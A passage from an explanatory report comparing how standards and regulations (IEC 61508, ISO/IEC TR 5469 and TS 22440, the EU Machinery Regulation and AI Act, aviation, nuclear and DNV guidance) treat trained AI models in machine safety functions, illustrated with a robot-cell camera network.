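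Some failures give no such warning. When the worker in the earlier example knelt beside the arm, the network had already recognised her quickly as she walked in, so the recognition time was normal. The factory could instead count how often the network reports an empty cell while a second sensor still detects something inside. That count would reveal the problem, but only if someone had identified the restart as a hazard and the second sensor could detect a kneeling person.

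## What standards and laws require of AI in safety functions

Standards bodies and lawmakers are deciding how much of this evidence a trained model needs before it may perform a safety function. Many of their rules are still drafts or not in effect, and they mostly let the developer set the numbers.

### IEC 61508 and its revision

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its part on software rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), the scale of failure rates set out earlier. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. However, the entry in the standard covers only AI used for correcting faults.

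"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) nevertheless describes AI as previously forbidden in this field. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because the standard gave developers nothing they could use to justify a neural network. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, reported that IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI and that its revision would not add any.

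That plan changed. In February 2025 the IEC circulated a draft of the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote. The draft covers "class I" software, which engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards alone. It also covers "class II" software, which needs extra methods, but only when the draft is used together with a new specification, TS 22440.

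In the draft, IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified, but still lets a developer who has met every requirement claim the failure rate for the chosen SIL. For the camera network, those requirements would include TS 22440. The claimed rate would therefore be credible only to the extent that meeting those requirements limits the network's actual mistakes.

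Voting on the draft closed in May 2025. By 1 June 2026 IEC had moved the software part to the formal approval stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. That forecast may be out of date, since the same page lists the draft for voting as expected in early 2026, a year after it appeared.

### The classes and levels of TR 5469

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that offers non-binding guidance. The report classifies AI by how it is used and how far engineers can assure it. The table gives the levels of use, with examples from the robot cell.

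| Level | How the AI is used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The original camera network, which decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that reports signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model that drafts code for the safety controller |
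| B2 | Only during development, without automatic decisions | A model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The model that plans the arm's movements in the rebuilt cell |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer that counts finished castings |

Class III is for AI that engineers cannot assure with existing standards or with any known set of extra methods. At levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC know of no adequate approach for this class. At level D, existing safety standards are enough for every class, because separation from the AI protects the safety function.

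A single system can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that carry out the camera network's arithmetic can be class I, while ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to be class II or III. The camera network's class depends on how much it has to reduce the risk. Even the weakest SIL 1 target allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. At one entry an hour, showing by testing alone that the network meets this target would take about 300,000 independent entries without a miss. The network is class II for this purpose if engineers can justify the claim by other methods, and class III if they can't.

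In the rebuilt cell, the laser scanner and safety controller contain no trained model, so they can follow existing standards. The planning model cannot delay a stop, but it can steer the arm towards people and so make the guard act more often. This places it at level C rather than level D, since ISO/IEC use a change in the demand on a safety system as their example of level C.

The maintenance assistant fits the scheme less well. ISO/IEC cover AI in protective devices but offer no method for AI that informs users. The assistant would probably be at level C if technicians use its drafts to repair a safety valve or reset an alarm limit. The lack of a method is a considerable gap for a plant that uses AI mainly to instruct people.

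### From properties to acceptance criteria

For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, ISO/IEC divide the system into three stages: collecting data, deriving knowledge from the data, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, then the methods that address them, and finally the criteria for accepting the results. An overall argument connects these criteria to the tolerable risk. For the camera network, the result might look like this:

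| Stage | Property | Method | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Coverage of the conditions of use | Count images for each posture, load and lighting | At least 50 images of every listed combination |
| Training | Robustness to dust | Test with several thicknesses of dust | No rise in missed people up to a stated thickness |
| Classifying new images | Bounded response time | Time 10,000 images on the installed computer | None takes more than 0.2 seconds |

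The numbers here are invented, because ISO/IEC leave them to the project. A reviewer can check whether each combination has 50 images, but the scheme includes no justification for treating 50 as enough.

ISO/IEC also warn that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others, as in the earlier examples of retraining. Changes in the surroundings can also create risk. In their example, a model judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If someone increases the machine's speed, the same distance can become unsafe even though the model's inputs have not changed. ISO/IEC want teams to plan for updates from the earliest design stages.

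Learning in operation is acceptable only at level D because, as ISO/IEC explain in their introduction, a continually changing model moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Both the original camera network and the planning model in the rebuilt cell would therefore have to be frozen during use.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 does not fit every kind of AI. He reads it as describing systems in which an ordinary program queries a model that contains knowledge, for example to make a prediction. Adaptive control works differently. For example, in a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the 2000s, a neural network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could keep flying normally when some control surfaces failed.

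Part of this objection may be about wording. The passage Ladkin quotes refers to an algorithm and a model, while the corresponding text published by ISO/IEC refers to a model and its parameters. But a controller that learns in flight cannot be at level D, because it directly affects the aircraft's safety. TR 5469 therefore provides no way to justify using it under either wording.

### TS 22440, the successor

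TS 22440 is a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469 it can set requirements. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The committee comment period on the examples closed in April 2026, and that part still has to pass the later stages of approval.

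*Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the scope of the first part. That part is meant to set requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing safety standards. The requirements would apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and to AI used in developing safety functions. In the robot cell, the camera network could fall under the first case and the scanner under the second.

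The scope alone does not determine how many tests a developer must run or what failure rate a model may have. There will also be a gap if the new IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is finished, because the standard will cover class II software before the requirements for that software are available.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Compliance with a standard is usually voluntary, but EU law binds anyone who sells a machine in the EU. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to have an outside body assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems when they are built into a machine. Makers of many other machines may assess their own products.

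The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A camera network that retrains itself every night clearly qualifies. The maker of a frozen network could argue that the network evolved only during development and is therefore exempt. This reading would give makers a reason to freeze their models, but it would also exempt networks with serious gaps in their training data from the outside assessment.

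Control systems must also prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must always be able to correct it. Makers must enable a record of the safety software versions installed after sale that remains available for five years, and must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records would give an investigator much of the traceability described in the previous section.

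A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrained the camera network without the manufacturer could therefore become legally responsible for assessing the result.

### The EU AI Act

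The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, it treats a safety component of a machine as high-risk if the machinery rules require an outside assessment. The unclear meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore affect the camera network's status under both laws. The maintenance assistant is probably not high-risk, because it is not a safety component of a machine and the Act does not list chemical plants as critical infrastructure.

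Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become later inputs.

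No article translates "appropriate" into a number of missed people, and a declared accuracy would not tell the factory which people the network misses.

The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider set out in advance in the documents for that assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the Act does not prescribe a protocol in the same detail. If the developers had planned to add images of new work clothes and stayed within their stated limits, they could probably avoid a new assessment.

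According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The machinery rules will therefore apply for more than 18 months before any high-risk duties apply to such products. Makers of machinery also need to check the amended text, because lawmakers debated how far the two laws should overlap.

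### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on how to develop a trained component. The second issue of the EU Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team. It does not cover more autonomous systems. It also excludes learning in operation, because the model must be frozen when the agency approves it.

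The agency calls its approach "learning assurance". Applicants define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They then estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data, and test its stability and robustness. Finally, they check that the model on the aircraft's computer still behaves like the one they trained. In the robot cell, this last step would be the comparison of stored images on the old and new setups. The paper lists what applicants must measure but sets no single pass mark for all uses. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal material for the same kinds of AI.

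The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a report from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The report recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its operators, before those of the AI component. Engineers can then look for uses in which the rest of the system can tolerate the component's unreliability.

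Adelard say that learning during operation could help a system adapt when its inputs slowly change, but that engineers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. They consider this "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and generally assume that training ends before the system enters service. Aviation makes the same restriction a condition of approval, while the consultants base it on their judgement of what engineers can prove.

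They also differ in how they treat people. Adelard warn that operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who recognise the symptoms of an AI fault as it develops, which is demanding. ISO/IEC point out that human supervision can also add risk. In their example, an automated car slows down for black ice, and the driver, who hasn't noticed the ice, takes over because he can't see why the car is going so slowly.

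Many proposed nuclear uses of AI are in design or maintenance, where the consultants Adelard say it may be easier to check the output before anyone relies on it. Robots could also clean up old sites, and image analysis could find anomalies in inspection data. Adelard are concerned that bought-in products will increasingly contain code written by language models, which could bring AI into a plant whose operator never chose to use it.

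The report is advice to the regulator, not a rule for operators. It follows several years of preparation, including a 2023 "regulatory sandbox" trial in which ONR and others used example safety cases to explore AI. In September 2024 ONR published a joint paper on AI with the Canadian and US nuclear regulators.

### DNV's continuous assurance

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has its own recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671. It sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces requirements for the AI component, its use and the evidence about it (Hafver, 2025, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a DNV presentation).

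The practice allows several organisations to share the work. Each produces an "assurance module" with its own claims and evidence, and "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For the maintenance assistant, the vendor could claim in its module that a named model version will stay in use for six months. The plant could rely on this claim when it reports in its own module how often drafts omit the step to drain the line. If the vendor replaced the model early and the contract required it to tell the plant, the plant would know which part of its argument had failed.

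DNV take the idea further in their later position paper, calling for continuous assurance that adapts as the system changes. They want to combine safety cases with MLOps, the methods software teams use to release and monitor trained models. The framework covers the AI component, the system around it, the conditions of use and the organisation in charge.

Continuous assurance suits a system that changes every few weeks better than a certificate issued once does. But it still has the limits of monitoring described earlier, because reviewing the data every day does not make evidence about rare failures arrive sooner. DNV also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in continuous assurance.

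### How the documents compare

| Document | Properties it names | Measurable limit | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Safety integrity | Failure rates for each SIL, but none specific to trained models | Sets requirements for modifying safety-related software |
| TR 5469 | Explainability, transparency and resilience, among others | Left to the project | Learning in operation only at level D; plan updates from the start |
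| TS 22440, draft | Promises requirements on properties | None in the published scope | Not part of the published scope |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety and reliability of control systems | No failure rate for trained models | No learned change that could create a hazard; rules for substantial modifications |
| AI Act | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and consistency | "Appropriate" level; the provider declares the accuracy | New assessment after a substantial modification, with an exemption for planned learning |
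| EU aviation agency's concept paper | Robustness, stability, explainability and performance on new data | The applicant proposes the figures | Model frozen at approval |
| Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator | Specification, transparency and justified trust | The report aims to characterise AI uses, not to set limits | Assumes no learning in operation |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Trustworthiness, which can include safety, security and fairness | Requirements come from the assurance process | Frequent updating of the assurance |

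The table has no separate row for repeatability, the property many engineers would ask for first. The AI Act's requirement for consistent performance comes close, but a system could meet it while giving slightly different scores on each run. Most of the documents address repeatability indirectly, by restricting learning during operation.

### What a certificate covers

A "SIL 2" label on a product that contains AI may refer only to the hardware, so a buyer can't assume from it that an assessor has approved the trained model. The IEC notes in the draft that the SIL concept can apply to hardware that runs class I, II or III software. A computer could therefore have a very low rate of random failures and still run a network that fails to detect people who are kneeling.

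The IEC also explains that applying the standard to one part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL. A useful certificate for the robot cell would therefore specify the complete function, the model version, the operating conditions and the changes that require a new assessment.

The developers of the Korean soldering robot described earlier did not claim that its AI-based guard was certified, and nobody had certified the humanoid robot's balance software.

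### Too strict or too vague

Critics who find the rules too strict argue that excluding AI deprives people of its benefits. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* argues that AI in safety-related systems could support cleaner energy and more sustainable cities, and presents the AI Act as a welcome way to allow this. Excluding AI can also reduce safety, for example if a trained model could recognise people whom a conventional scanner misses. Standards writers have accepted part of this criticism. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to a railway software standard, would encourage AI in areas not critical to safety and clarify that the existing restrictions mainly concern safety-related functions.

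Other critics find the rules too vague to test against. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. Developers must therefore use alternative safety arguments, and the IET warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. Nemko, a certification company, lists the lack of numerical links to SILs among the limitations of TR 5469. Given the same 2,000 staged entries, one assessor could accept the camera network as class II while another rejects it as class III.

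IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe the SIL for a particular machine, but it gives each SIL a failure rate, so once people have chosen a level, they know what they have to show. A requirement for "appropriate accuracy" gives them no such target. Supporters of flexible rules can reply that no single accuracy figure would suit both a robot cell and an aircraft, but setting a target for each level, as IEC 61508 does, doesn't require a single figure.

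For frozen models, the complaint about vagueness is the stronger one, because developers cannot plan their tests without knowing what an assessor will accept. The complaint about strictness is less convincing because much of the difficulty comes from the SIL targets, which conventional systems must meet too, and the restriction on learning in operation reflects a lack of methods for assuring a system that keeps changing. Worked examples in TS 22440 could reduce the vagueness if they include actual test results, the acceptance limits and the reasons for choosing those limits.
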